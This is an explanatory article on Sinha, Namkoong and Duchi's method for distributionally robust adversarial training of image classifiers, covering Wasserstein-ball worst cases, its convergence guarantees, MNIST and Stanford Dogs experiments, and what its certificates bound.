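# Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi's "Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training"

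## Background: adversarial examples and worst-case data distributions

Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017) proposed training a machine-learning model against an adversary who alters the training data, subject to a penalty that grows with the size of each alteration. When the model's loss varies smoothly with its input and the penalty is high enough, the training provably converges. It also yields a certificate, a computable upper bound on the model's average loss under any data distribution within a chosen distance of the original.

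Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi, all at Stanford, posted the paper on the preprint server arXiv on 29 October 2017. They gave an oral presentation of it at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference, under a narrower title, *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*. The fifth arXiv version, dated 1 May 2020, is longer and has a fourth author, Riccardo Volpi of the Istituto Italiano di Tecnologia. It adds explicit bounds on how smooth particular neural networks are, larger experiments, and measurements of the gap between the theoretical bounds and the damage that actual attacks do.

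### Adversarial training as it stood in 2017

Ordinary training is called empirical risk minimization (ERM). A model has parameters $\theta$, and a loss function $\ell(\theta; z)$ measures how badly it does on an example $z$, usually an input $x$ with its correct label $y$. ERM picks the parameters with the lowest average loss on the training examples, in the hope that average loss will also be low on fresh examples from the same distribution, $P_0$. By 2017, this was largely true for image classifiers. But ERM gives no guarantee about inputs that $P_0$ would almost never produce.

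In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) used numerical optimization to search for the smallest change to an image that would make a classifier give a wrong label of their choosing. For every network and sample they tried, they found a change that was hard to see. They called the altered images adversarial examples. AlexNet, a well-known image classifier of the time, labelled several altered photographs "ostrich". Random noise does far less harm. On handwritten digits, noise that made the images hardly readable still left accuracy at 51%, while much smaller adversarial changes reduced it to zero. The weakness was not specific to one training run, since networks trained on entirely different data also misclassified many of the altered images.

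*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) attributes adversarial examples to networks behaving too much like linear functions. Adding a perturbation $\eta$ to $x$ changes a linear score $w \cdot x$ by $w \cdot \eta$. If $\eta$ shifts each of $n$ inputs by $\epsilon$ in the direction of the matching weight's sign, the score rises by $\epsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average absolute value of the weights, so small shifts across many inputs can add up to a large change. For an image of 784 pixels, with $m = 0.05$ and a shift of 0.1 per pixel, the score rises by about 3.9.

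The same reasoning gives a fast attack. The fast gradient sign method treats the loss as linear around $x$ and takes the one step that would be optimal if it were:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x \ell(\theta; x, y)\big).$$

Goodfellow and colleagues' method needs only one gradient computation to perturb an input, which made adversarial training practical. At each update, they perturbed the training inputs anew against the current model and trained equally on the clean and perturbed versions. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, this cut the error rate on such perturbed inputs from 89.4% to 17.9%. These figures only measure resistance to the attack used in training, and a stronger attack might succeed much more often.

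Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote down the problem that this kind of training tries to solve:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_0}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} \ell(\theta; x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

The inner maximum describes a pointwise adversary, who may move each input by at most a fixed distance $\epsilon$. The fast gradient method approximates this maximum with a single step. The projected-gradient method takes many small steps, recomputing the gradient each time and moving in the direction of its sign. If a step leaves the allowed ball around the original $x$, the method moves the point back to the nearest point inside. By training against this attack, Mądry and colleagues kept 89% accuracy on MNIST under the strongest attacks they tried, and 46% on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in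 ten classes.

They had no proof that the method finds the worst perturbation. They started it from 100,000 random points around each of several images, and the final losses clustered tightly with no outliers. They inferred from this that other gradient-based attacks would do little better, but granted that some isolated and much worse perturbation might still exist.

Finding a bad perturbation shows that the worst-case loss is at least as high as the loss it causes. A guarantee needs an upper bound, which no amount of unsuccessful searching can provide. Sinha and colleagues set out to provide one. They also proved that finding the worst perturbation is NP-hard for networks made of ReLUs, the common units that output $\max(0, x)$, so a fast search that always succeeds on these networks is unlikely to exist.

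Formal verification can bound the effect of an attack, but it can require a lot of computation. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) presents a solver that can prove that no perturbation of a given input within a set range changes a network's decision. Each ReLU is either active or inactive, so verifying a network with $n$ of them can split into as many as $2^n$ linear problems. The solver postpones these splits and often avoids them. It was applied to 45 networks from a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, each with 300 ReLUs. This was progress over earlier dedicated tools, which had handled a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 units, but image classifiers were already far larger. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) presents a version for convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition.

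In *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, Wong and Kolter enclose all the internal activations that a bounded perturbation could produce in a larger convex region, and train the network to keep its worst-case loss over that region low. The resulting test flags every adversarial example, but also flags some examples that are not adversarial. In the 2020 version of their paper, Sinha and colleagues acknowledged that such relaxations had some success but doubted that they would scale to large networks. They placed their own method between the heuristics and the verifiers, with rigorous guarantees for small to moderate amounts of robustness.

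### Worst cases over distributions

Their starting point was to let the adversary choose a whole data distribution. In distributionally robust optimization (DRO), one fixes a set $\mathcal{P}$ of distributions around $P_0$ and looks for the parameters whose worst average loss over that set is lowest:

$$\min_\theta \; \sup_{P \in \mathcal{P}} \; \mathbb{E}_{P}[\ell(\theta; Z)].$$

Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015), in *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric*, trace the idea to Scarf's 1958 study of a newsvendor who must order stock without knowing the distribution of demand. The set $\mathcal{P}$ should be large enough to contain the distribution of the data the model will be used on, but small enough to exclude absurd distributions that would make the model needlessly conservative. If $\mathcal{P}$ contains only the distribution of the training data,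 the problem reduces to ERM.

Sinha and colleagues take $\mathcal{P}$ to be all distributions within a Wasserstein distance $\rho$ of $P_0$, where $\rho$ is the radius. The distance rests on a cost $c(z, z')$ for moving a unit of probability mass from $z$ to $z'$, typically the squared distance between them. A coupling of two distributions $P$ and $Q$ is a joint distribution $M$ over pairs $(Z, Z')$ in which $Z$ on its own has distribution $P$ and $Z'$ on its own has distribution $Q$. It amounts to a shipping plan, with an entry for how much mass goes from each point of $P$ to each point of $Q$. The Wasserstein distance is the average cost of the cheapest plan:

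$$W_c(P, Q) \;=\; \inf_{M} \int c(z, z') \, dM(z, z'),$$

where the infimum, the lowest value that plans can approach, runs over all couplings $M$ of $P$ and $Q$.

Suppose that $P$ has half its mass at 0 and half at 10 on a line, and that $Q$ has half at 1 and half at 12. One coupling moves the mass at 0 to 1 and the mass at 10 to 12. With squared distance as the transport cost, its total cost is ½ · 1 + ½ · 4 = 2.5. Another coupling moves the mass at 0 to 12 and the mass at 10 to 1, and its total cost is ½ · 144 + ½ · 81 = 112.5. Every other coupling is a mixture of these two and has a total cost between theirs, so the Wasserstein distance is 2.5.

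The main alternatives to Wasserstein sets use f-divergences, such as the well-known Kullback-Leibler divergence, which compare the probabilities that two distributions give to the same points. In the example, the Kullback-Leibler divergence of $Q$ from $P$ is infinite because $Q$ has all its mass where $P$ has none. If the points stay at 0 and 10 but their weights change from 50:50 to 40:60, the divergence of the new distribution from the old is only about 0.02. The Wasserstein distance is 10, because a tenth of the mass moves ten units at a transport cost of 100 per unit of mass. A Kullback-Leibler set around the training data therefore contains only reweightings of the training examples. A Wasserstein ball also contains distributions on points outside the training data, but the distance grows quickly when mass shifts between distant groups. Sinha and colleagues describe f-divergences as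 effective when the possible data points are fixed, and Wasserstein balls as offering, "in a sense", robustness to unseen data.

Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn argue for Wasserstein balls when the data are continuous. A Kullback-Leibler ball around a finite training sample cannot contain a continuous true distribution, because every distribution in the ball puts positive probability on each exact training point. A Wasserstein ball of suitable radius contains the true distribution with high probability. Gao and Kleywegt (2016), in *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance*, compared the two kinds of set numerically in a problem with uncertain demand and judged the Wasserstein worst-case distributions more realistic.

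Those worst cases are hard to compute because the supremum runs over infinitely many distributions. According to Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn, the best earlier methods relied on global optimization, which was slow and might miss the optimum. A duality argument breaks the problem into a separate search for each training point, which looks for the place to move the point that maximizes the loss minus a penalty for the distance moved. That search is easy if the loss is a concave function of the data, with a single peak, or the maximum of a few concave functions, since one can maximize each in turn and keep the best result. For such losses, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn turned the worst-case calculation into a finite convex program, and in many cases a linear one.

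Shafieezadeh-Abadeh, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015), in *Distributionally Robust Logistic Regression*, also found a tractable form for logistic regression. The model depends on the input only through a linear score $w \cdot x$, and moving $x$ by a distance $d$ changes the score by at most $d$ times the size of $w$. If the adversary cannot change the labels, the worst-case loss is the ordinary loss plus a penalty on the size of the weights, which is regularized logistic regression. A later tutorial, *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2019), lists other classification losses with tractable forms, each a function of a single score.

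The loss of a deep network fits none of these patterns. It can have many local maxima as a function of the input, so the search at each training point is as hard as the one attempted by the projected-gradient method. Sinha and colleagues avoid this by fixing the penalty for distance instead of the radius, and setting the penalty high enough that the penalized loss has only one local maximum.

### How the two adversaries compare

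Staib and Jegelka, in *Distributionally Robust Deep Learning as a Generalization of Adversarial Training*, worked in parallel on the same connection and presented their results at a workshop of NIPS 2017, another leading machine-learning conference. They measure distance with $W_p$: raise each distance to the power $p$, average under the cheapest plan, and take the $p$-th root. For any fixed model and any $p \ge 1$ they proved that

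$$\mathbb{E}_{P_0}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} \ell(\theta; x+\delta, y)\Big] \;\le\; \sup_{W_p(P, P_0) \le \epsilon} \mathbb{E}_{P}[\ell(\theta; x, y)],$$

with equality at $p = \infty$. The proof is short. A pointwise adversary sends every input to some new position no more than $\epsilon$ away. The altered inputs form a new distribution, and the adversary's own moves are a shipping plan that reaches it at an average cost within the limit. So the distributional adversary could have picked that distribution too, and may have better options.

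The distributional adversary is stronger because it has one budget to share among all the points. With two training points, $p = 2$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the pointwise adversary can move each point by up to 0.1. The distributional adversary can instead leave one point alone and move the other by 0.14, which can raise the loss more if the second point is close to the boundary between two classes. It can also make every move available to the pointwise adversary, so an upper bound on the loss under the distributional adversary holds for the pointwise one too. Sinha and colleagues use squared distance, so in their terms a bound at radius $\rho = \epsilon^2$ covers an attacker who moves every input by up to $\epsilon$.

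In Staib and Jegelka's experiment, training against the theoretically stronger adversary did not produce the stronger defense. They trained MNIST classifiers in several ways, including WRM (Sinha and colleagues' method), and attacked each with an iterated version of the fast gradient method. Their one-step distributional method was competitive with WRM and their multi-step one did better, but ordinary adversarial training with the iterated attack outperformed them all. Staib and Jegelka suggested that the distributional algorithms might not be reaching the optimum, or that a model trained to resist the stronger adversary may be less robust to the weaker one. The test also favored ordinary adversarial training, which had used the same kind of pointwise attack.

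They also raised a practical objection to fixing the penalty for distance. Their own problem, with $p = 2$, Euclidean distance and a penalty in place of the constraint, is equivalent to the approach of Sinha and colleagues, but no closed formula gives the penalty that corresponds to a desired $\epsilon$.

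## Training on penalized perturbations, and results against image attacks

### From a radius to a penalty

With a fixed radius, the adversary can pick any distribution within Wasserstein distance $\rho$ of $P_0$, and distance costs nothing up to that limit. Sinha and colleagues remove the limit and charge the adversary $\gamma$ per unit of transport cost. Training then minimizes the most the adversary can gain after paying:

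$$F(\theta) = \sup_P \big\{ \mathbb{E}_P[\ell(\theta; Z)] - \gamma W_c(P, P_0) \big\}.$$

A higher penalty makes it more expensive to move data, so the adversary moves it less.

The supremum still runs over every possible distribution, but it now splits into a separate search at each data point. $W_c(P, P_0)$ is the cost of the cheapest shipping plan from $P_0$ to $P$. The adversary wants that cost to be low anyway, so choosing $P$ and then finding the cheapest plan amounts to choosing a plan $M$ directly. If $Z_0$ is where a unit of mass starts and $Z$ is where it ends up, the adversary maximizes

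$$\mathbb{E}_M[\ell(\theta; Z) - \gamma c(Z, Z_0)].$$

The plan only has to start from $P_0$. With a fixed radius, the points would compete for one budget, but here each pays its own way, and the destination of one has no effect on what another can do. The best plan therefore sends each point to wherever its own loss minus its own charge is highest. That highest value is the robust surrogate:

$$\phi_\gamma(\theta; z_0) = \sup_z \big\{ \ell(\theta; z) - \gamma c(z, z_0) \big\}, \qquad F(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{P_0}[\phi_\gamma(\theta; Z)].$$

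Since $P_0$ is unknown, training uses the average surrogate over the training examples.

A companion formula links the penalty back to the radius:

$$\sup_{W_c(P, P_0) \le \rho} \mathbb{E}_P[\ell(\theta; Z)] = \inf_{\gamma \ge 0} \big\{ \gamma\rho + \mathbb{E}_{P_0}[\phi_\gamma(\theta; Z)] \big\}.$$

Both equalities come from earlier work by Blanchet and Murthy and by Gao and Kleywegt. Sinha and colleagues added a less general proof, for continuous convex costs. The penalty that attains the infimum depends on the weights, so it shifts during training, and it may be low enough to make the searches hard. Sinha and colleagues therefore choose a penalty instead of setting the radius in advance. After training, they measure the average transport cost of the adversary's perturbations at that penalty, and this is the achieved robustness.

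For classification, Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi set the cost of changing a label to infinity, so the adversary can alter only the input. Setting an infinite cost for changes outside one region of an image can similarly confine the adversary to that region.

### Why a high penalty makes the search easy

Finding the worst point is still hard if the penalized loss has many local peaks. Sinha and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the loss is smooth in the input: its gradient changes by at most $L$ times the distance moved. They also assume that the cost curves upward at a rate of at least one in every direction, as half the squared distance does. Write $f(z) = \ell(\theta; z) - \gamma c(z, z_0)$. The loss can curve upward at a rate of at most $L$, and the charge pulls the curvature down by at least $\gamma$, so

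$$f(z') \le f(z) + \langle \nabla f(z),\, z' - z \rangle - \frac{\gamma - L}{2} \|z' - z\|^2.$$

When $\gamma > L$, the last term is negative and $f$ is strongly concave, so it has exactly one peak. Gradient ascent converges to that peak at a linear rate, meaning the error shrinks by at least a constant factor at each step. The experiments use plain squared distance, which has twice the curvature, so any penalty above $L/2$ is enough.

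Take a single data point at 1, with loss $z^2/2$, cost $(z-1)^2/2$ and penalty 3. The gradient of the loss is $z$, so $L = 1$. The adversary maximizes

$$\frac{z^2}{2} - \frac{3(z-1)^2}{2},$$

whose slope is $z - 3(z-1) = 3 - 2z$. The slope is zero at 1.5, where the loss is 1.125 and the charge 0.375. The surrogate is therefore 0.75, compared with a clean loss of 0.5. Gradient ascent from 1 with a step size of 0.25 moves to 1.25, then 1.375, then 1.4375, halving the remaining distance each time.

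For any penalty $\gamma$ above 1, the worst point in this example is $\gamma/(\gamma - 1)$. At a penalty of 101 it is 1.01, and training on it would be almost the same as training on the original point. At 1.1 it is 11. At exactly 1 the squared terms cancel, leaving $z - 1/2$, which grows without bound as $z$ increases. Below 1 the loss grows faster than the penalty term. In both cases there is no worst point and the surrogate is infinite.

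The same trade-off holds for a neural network. Where the penalized loss is at its maximum, the gradient of the loss must balance the gradient of the penalty. With squared distance, the adversary therefore moves an input by $\|\nabla_x \ell\| / (2\gamma)$, with the gradient taken at the perturbed point. A penalty that is very high relative to the gradients makes the search easy but hardly moves the data. Much of the experimental evidence depends on whether some range of penalties is high enough to keep the search easy and low enough to move the data usefully.

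### The training algorithm and its convergence

Each update of WRM, Sinha and colleagues' method, has three steps:

1. Sample a training example $z^t$.
2. Starting from $z^t$, use gradient ascent on $\ell(\theta^t; z) - \gamma c(z, z^t)$ to find a point $\hat z^t$ whose value is within $\epsilon$ of the maximum.
3. Update the weights by gradient descent on the loss at that point: $\theta^{t+1} = \theta^t - \alpha_t \nabla_\theta \ell(\theta^t; \hat z^t)$, where $\alpha_t$ is the step size.

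In the last step, the algorithm treats $\hat z^t$ as an ordinary training example, even though the worst point moves when the weights change. This is valid because the peak is unique. At the peak, a small shift in $z$ has no first-order effect on $f$, so the gradient of the surrogate with respect to the weights equals the gradient of the loss at the worst point. If several distant peaks tied for highest, the surrogate could have a kink at those weights, and this argument would fail.

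Projected-gradient training alternates in the same way, but with no assurance of a single peak. With WRM and a high enough penalty, Sinha and colleagues could prove convergence. In the 2020 version, the bound after $T$ updates with a suitable constant step size is

$$\frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \mathbb{E}\big[\|\nabla F(\theta^t)\|^2\big] \;\le\; 4\sigma \sqrt{\frac{L_\phi \Delta_F}{T}} \;+\; \frac{4 L_{\theta z}^2}{\gamma - L}\, \epsilon.$$

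Here $\Delta_F$ bounds how far the starting objective is above its lowest value, $\sigma^2$ bounds the variance of the sampled gradients, and $L_\phi$ is the smoothness constant of the surrogate in the weights. $L_{\theta z}$ bounds how fast the weight gradient changes as the input changes.

The square-root term shrinks as $1/\sqrt{T}$, the standard rate for stochastic gradient descent on smooth non-convex problems. The other term comes from inexact ascent. Further training doesn't reduce it, but more ascent steps reduce it quickly because the search converges at a linear rate. Both terms grow as the penalty $\gamma$ decreases toward $L$, since $L_\phi$ includes a fraction with $\gamma - L$ in the denominator.

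The theorem guarantees only that the gradient becomes small on average, so training approaches a stationary point, where small changes to the weights no longer help to first order. For a deep network, that point may not be the best set of weights. If the loss is convex in the weights, as in logistic regression, the method converges to the optimum at the same rate.

Sinha and colleagues say moderate robustness has "essentially no computational or statistical cost" for smooth losses. This holds for the number of updates, but each update includes an inner search for a perturbation. Their TensorFlow implementation took 5 to 10 times as long as ERM, about as long as other kinds of adversarial training.

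### Why ReLU networks lose the guarantee

The slope of a ReLU jumps from 0 to 1 at zero, so the gradient of a ReLU network's loss generally jumps too. This means no finite $L$ exists, and no penalty is high enough to guarantee a single peak. Sinha and colleagues' NP-hardness result for ReLU networks, which they credit essentially to Katz and colleagues, is consistent with this.

That is a worst-case result, and particular trained networks may be much easier to attack. The proof also lets each input coordinate vary within a fixed interval, whereas WRM penalizes perturbations.

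Sinha and colleagues recommend smooth activations instead, particularly the exponential linear unit (ELU). An ELU outputs $x$ when $x$ is positive and $e^x - 1$ when it is negative, so its slope approaches 1 from both sides of zero. Sigmoids would also work. A smooth network has a finite $L$ for any fixed weights, but $L$ may be very large, and with a penalty weight below $L$ the search can be as difficult as before.

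They illustrated the difference with a small synthetic problem. They drew points in the plane from a normal distribution, labeled them by whether they fell inside or outside a circle, and removed those near the boundary. They trained networks with two hidden layers, of four and two units, using ERM, the fast gradient method and WRM, each with ReLU and ELU activations. About 70% of the points were inside the circle, so a robust classifier should push its boundary outward to protect the larger class. WRM did this more than the other methods with both activations. Its boundary was also symmetric with ELUs but bulged in some directions with ReLUs, although both networks used 15 ascent steps.

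### Attacks on MNIST

For the main image test, Sinha and colleagues trained a small convolutional network with ELUs on MNIST. They set the penalty to about 0.37 without first checking that it exceeded $L$, but a later check indicated that the search was strongly concave for 98% of the training data. They compared WRM with ERM and with training against three pointwise attacks: the fast gradient method, its iterated version and the projected-gradient method. All iterative methods took 15 steps in both training and attacks.

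To match the budgets, Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi measured WRM's achieved robustness, which is the mean squared distance it moved images during training. They then let the other methods move each image by up to the square root of that value. WRM could still move some images further than others.

All the models reached at least 99% accuracy on clean test images. Under projected-gradient attacks, every form of adversarial training did better than ERM, and WRM did best. This held whether the attack limited the Euclidean size of the perturbation or its maximum norm, the largest change to any pixel. The ranking was similar under the two fast-gradient attacks. Adversarial training used only Euclidean perturbations, so none of the models had been trained against maximum-norm attacks.

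Sinha and colleagues also attacked the models with WRM's own penalized perturbations and measured how far the test images moved. A short distance means that the loss has a small gradient near the image, so the adversary gains little by moving it further. The distances differed by orders of magnitude between training methods, and WRM's were the smallest at nearly every penalty. When they lowered the penalty until each model misclassified a given digit, the altered images tended to look like the predicted digit for WRM, but less consistently for the other models. These results suggest that WRM flattened the loss around the data, though the test used the same kind of perturbation as WRM's training.

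The advantage did not extend to large perturbations. With the penalty halved, the methods' results were harder to distinguish, and the search was no longer strongly concave for over 10% of the data. Sinha and colleagues also compared WRM with methods trained on maximum-norm perturbations, the more common practice. At a small training budget, WRM matched them. At a large one, it did better on clean images and under imperceptible attacks but worse under large attacks, especially in the maximum norm. They acknowledge that WRM becomes "another heuristic" for large perturbations.

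Switching WRM itself to the maximum norm does not restore the guarantee. The squared maximum norm depends only on the coordinate that moves furthest, so subtracting it does not add downward curvature in every direction. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi devised an approximate algorithm for this case and saw similar trends.

In the 2020 version, Sinha and colleagues also tried penalties high enough for the theory to apply. The upper bounds on $L$ that they computed from each network's weights were between one and two million. The table gives test error on clean images and under projected-gradient attacks that changed each pixel by up to the amount shown.

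| Training | Clean | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 1.5% | 96.5% | 100% | 100% |
| WRM, penalty 1 | 1.5% | 11.2% | 48.4% | 91.6% |
| WRM, penalty 100 | 1.5% | 91.6% | 100% | 100% |
| WRM, penalty 10,000 | 1.5% | 96.5% | 100% | 100% |
| WRM, penalty 10 million | 1.5% | 96.6% | 100% | 100% |

Only the last penalty exceeds the bound. At that penalty, WRM was no better than ERM because the perturbed training images were practically identical to the originals. WRM made a large difference at a penalty of 1, but the bound did not guarantee that the search was concave there.

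They tried to close the gap by regularizing the weights, which lowers the bound. The heaviest regularization brought it down to about 800 but raised clean error to around 12%. A penalty of 1,000 then satisfied the theory's condition, but the error under attacks of size 0.05 was 43.6%, against 43.3% for ERM. They could not easily find a setting that met the bound, kept clean error below 10% and clearly improved on ERM. The bound is conservative, so the theory may hold at lower penalties than it indicates, but these results do not demonstrate that.

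The small-budget MNIST results are therefore good evidence that training on penalized perturbations works as a heuristic, but much weaker evidence that the convergence theory explains why it works. They also come from one small network on an easy dataset, and the error comparisons used pointwise attacks rather than the stronger distributional adversary in the theory.

### Stanford Dogs

The expanded 2020 paper adds a harder task, sorting photographs of dogs into 120 breeds. Sinha and colleagues used 2,000 training images from the Stanford Dogs dataset, resized to 224 × 224 pixels, and started from ResNet-50, a large image classifier already trained on ImageNet photos. Their bound on $L$ for the whole network was too large to be useful, even when they replaced the ReLUs with smooth activations.

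They therefore ran the theoretically justified version of WRM on the network's internal features instead of on pixels. The pretrained network stayed fixed and turned each photograph into a 7 × 7 × 2,048 array of features, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. They trained a small classifier with ELUs on these features and set the penalty at 100,000, far above the classifier's bound on $L$ of 822.5. With 20 ascent steps per example, the inner search visibly converged.

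This shows that the method's assumptions can be satisfied when it runs on features from a large network. It does not establish robustness to altered photographs, because the adversary changed the features directly, and a small change to the pixels might produce a large change in the features. The perturbations were also tiny. At that penalty, even a loss gradient of length 100 would move the array of about 100,000 features by a total distance of 0.0005.

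In a companion experiment, Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi trained all of ResNet-50 on perturbed pixels with a penalty of 1, and matched the other methods' budgets as they had on MNIST. This version had no guarantee. They tested the models with projected-gradient and penalized attacks and described WRM as "competitive" with the other methods over the full range of perturbations, a more modest result than its lead on MNIST.

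### The conference reviews and a later extension

ICLR reviewers saw the paper under its original title, *Certifiable Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*. In December 2017, *An early overview of ICLR2018* (prlz77, 2017) ranked it first among the submissions, with an average score of 9.0 and no disagreement between reviewers. The average across all submissions was 5.23. The conference accepted only 23 papers, about 2% of submissions, as oral presentations, according to Paper Copilot's *ICLR 2018 Statistics*.

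Packt Hub, a technology news site, gives the same average score and reports praise for the paper's quality and originality, but also an objection that some key claims seemed inaccurate and that the paper lacked comparisons with proper baselines. The objection is surprising given unanimous scores of 9, and may have come from a public comment, which the review site also allowed. The point about baselines has some merit, because the main MNIST comparison used competing models trained on Euclidean perturbations, while WRM's weakness under large attacks is clearest in comparison with models trained on maximum-norm perturbations.

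*A Unified Wasserstein Distributional Robustness Framework for Adversarial Training* (Bui, Le and colleagues, 2022) developed distributional versions of stronger heuristic methods, such as projected-gradient training and TRADES, which balances accuracy on clean images against robustness. Both original methods perturb each example independently. Bui and colleagues reported better results with the distributional versions than with the originals. This supports adding a distributional adversary to methods that already work well, but it does not show that WRM outperforms those methods.

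## What the certificate guarantees, and where it applies

### A bound on the worst average loss

WRM lowers the average surrogate on the training examples. Theorem 3 of *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* uses the same average to bound the loss on unseen data that an adversary has moved. Suppose the loss never exceeds a constant $M$ in absolute value. Then, with probability at least $1 - e^{-t}$ over the draw of $n$ training examples,

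$$\sup_{W_c(P, P_0) \le \rho} \mathbb{E}_P[\ell(\theta; Z)] \;\le\; \gamma\rho + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \phi_\gamma(\theta; Z_i) + \epsilon_n(t)$$

for all weights, radii and penalties at once. The left side is the worst average loss over every distribution within $\rho$ of the true data distribution, which nobody observes. The first two terms on the right are computable if the search for each worst point succeeds. The last is a sampling error that shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$.

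The proof starts from the duality formula in the previous section. That formula takes the lowest value over all penalties, so any one penalty gives an upper bound. This bound includes the average surrogate over $P_0$, which the second step replaces with the average over the training data. If the losses of two models differ by at most $\delta$ on every input, their surrogates also differ by at most $\delta$, because the transport charge is the same for both. The usual generalization arguments for losses therefore also apply to surrogates. Sinha and colleagues contrast this with work by Lee and Raginsky, whose bounds require the training sample to be close to $P_0$ in Wasserstein distance, which can take a prohibitive amount of data even in moderate dimensions.

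For a fixed penalty parameter $\gamma$, the computable part of the bound is a straight line in $\rho$ with slope $\gamma$. The worst-case loss around the training data is a concave curve that lies on or below this line and touches it at the achieved robustness. At that radius, $\gamma\rho$ cancels the average penalty subtracted for perturbing the examples, so the line's height equals the average loss on the perturbed examples. Those examples form a distribution within the radius, so the worst-case loss is at least that large.

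The earlier example had a single data point at 1, loss $z^2/2$, cost $(z-1)^2/2$ and penalty 3. The adversary moved the point to 1.5, so the achieved robustness is 0.125 and the surrogate is 0.75. If that point is the whole data distribution, there is no sampling error and the certificate is $3\rho + 0.75$.

| Radius | Certificate at penalty 3 | True worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 0.125 | 1.125 | 1.125 |
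| 0.5 | 2.25 | 2 |

At radius 0.5, the adversary can move the point to 2. With a penalty of 2, the surrogate is 1 and the certificate is $2 \times 0.5 + 1 = 2$, which is exact. The theorem holds for every penalty at once, so a user can recompute the certificate with a penalty suited to the radius of interest, as long as the penalty is high enough for the search to work.

Theorem 4 shows that, for a given model and penalty, the achieved robustness (the average transport cost) on the training examples is close to that on fresh examples, with an error of order $\sqrt{d/n}$ for a model with $d$ parameters. The result requires the penalty $\gamma$ to exceed the smoothness constant $L$. When the weights change, the worst point then moves by at most the size of that change times a constant over $\gamma - L$, so it cannot jump to a distant peak. The radius at which the certificate is tightest is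 therefore a property of the model and the data distribution, not of the particular training sample.

### Population, test set and plotted curves

The sampling error in Theorem 3 depends on a covering number, the smallest number of models that can be chosen so that every other model's loss is within a given tolerance of some chosen model's loss on all inputs. For $d$ parameters, the error again grows as $\sqrt{d/n}$. With a million parameters and the 60,000 training images of MNIST, that ratio is about 4, before the constants in the bound, whereas a classifier that gives all ten digits equal probability has a loss of only 2.3. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that covering numbers can be prohibitively large for deep networks, and that the bounds may be too large for security-critical use.

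They also give a bound for a particular test set, which has no such term:

$$\frac{1}{n_{\text{test}}}\sum_i \sup_{c(z, z_i) \le \rho} \ell(\theta; z) \;\le\; \sup_{W_c(P, \hat P_{\text{test}}) \le \rho} \mathbb{E}_P[\ell(\theta; Z)] \;\le\; \gamma\rho + \frac{1}{n_{\text{test}}}\sum_i \phi_\gamma(\theta; z_i).$$

The left side is the average loss under a pointwise adversary, and the middle is the loss under the stronger distributional adversary. Both adversaries change the test sample $\hat P_{\text{test}}$, not the population it came from.

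Extending this guarantee from the test set to the population doesn't require Theorem 3. If someone fixes the model and the penalty before seeing the test data, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sample averages, adds only $M\sqrt{t/(2n_{\text{test}})}$ for a loss between 0 and $M$. With 10,000 test images and 95% confidence, this is about 1.2% of $M$. Theorem 3 needs the covering number because its bound holds for all models at once, including whichever one training selects.

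Sinha and colleagues plotted a certificate that leaves out the sampling error. It is $\gamma\rho$ plus the average surrogate on the training data, and they compared it with the worst-case loss on test data. In both the synthetic circle problem and MNIST, the certificate stayed above the test curve and almost touched it near the achieved robustness. This is good evidence that the training surrogate predicts worst-case test loss in these small problems. It does not prove a bound on the population's worst-case loss, and both curves are correct only if gradient ascent found the true maxima.

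### From average loss to error rates

All these bounds are on average loss. An average of 0.1 over 1,000 images could come from a loss of 5 on 20 of them and almost zero on the rest, and the certificate does not show which 20.

It does limit how many errors there can be. The softmax loss used for classification is $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct label. If the model misclassifies an input, some other label has at least as much probability, so $p_y$ is at most ½ and the loss is at least $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. Hence, for any distribution $P$,

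$$\Pr_P(\text{error}) \;\le\; \frac{\mathbb{E}_P[\ell(\theta; Z)]}{\log 2}.$$

A certificate of 0.1 means the error rate is at most about 14% for every distribution within the radius, but one above 0.69 puts no limit on the error rate.

The cap is valid, but certificates can be a poor way to choose between models. *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (Le, Dao and colleagues, 2025) proves that ranking models by worst-case loss always gives the same order as ranking them by worst-case error only if the loss is a positive multiple of the error indicator, plus an offset that may depend on the label. Softmax loss doesn't have this form, so the two rankings can differ.

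A simple case shows how badly the rankings can disagree. Suppose there are ten classes and every example has the same label. One model always gives the correct label 11% probability and the other nine 9.9% each, so it is always right but has a loss of 2.21. Another always gives the correct label 49% and a wrong one 51%, so it is always wrong but has a loss of 0.71. Neither model responds to its input, so the adversary has no effect, and the model that is always wrong has the lower worst-case loss. These models are contrived, but Le and colleagues also found pairs of trained CIFAR-10 classifiers that the two criteria ranked in opposite orders.

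Le and colleagues' attack experiments show how demanding the distributional guarantee is. One CIFAR-10 classifier had 84.6% accuracy on clean images. AutoAttack, a standard suite of pointwise attacks, reduced this to 55.5% when it could change each pixel by up to 8/255. When the attacker could instead share the budget across images, with a root-mean-square limit of 8/255, accuracy fell to 25.2%. Any valid certificate against the distributional adversary must therefore give an error bound of at least 74.8% at that radius, while the pointwise attacks caused 44.5% errors. Even the tightest possible distributional certificate would be very pessimistic for someone worried only about pointwise attacks.

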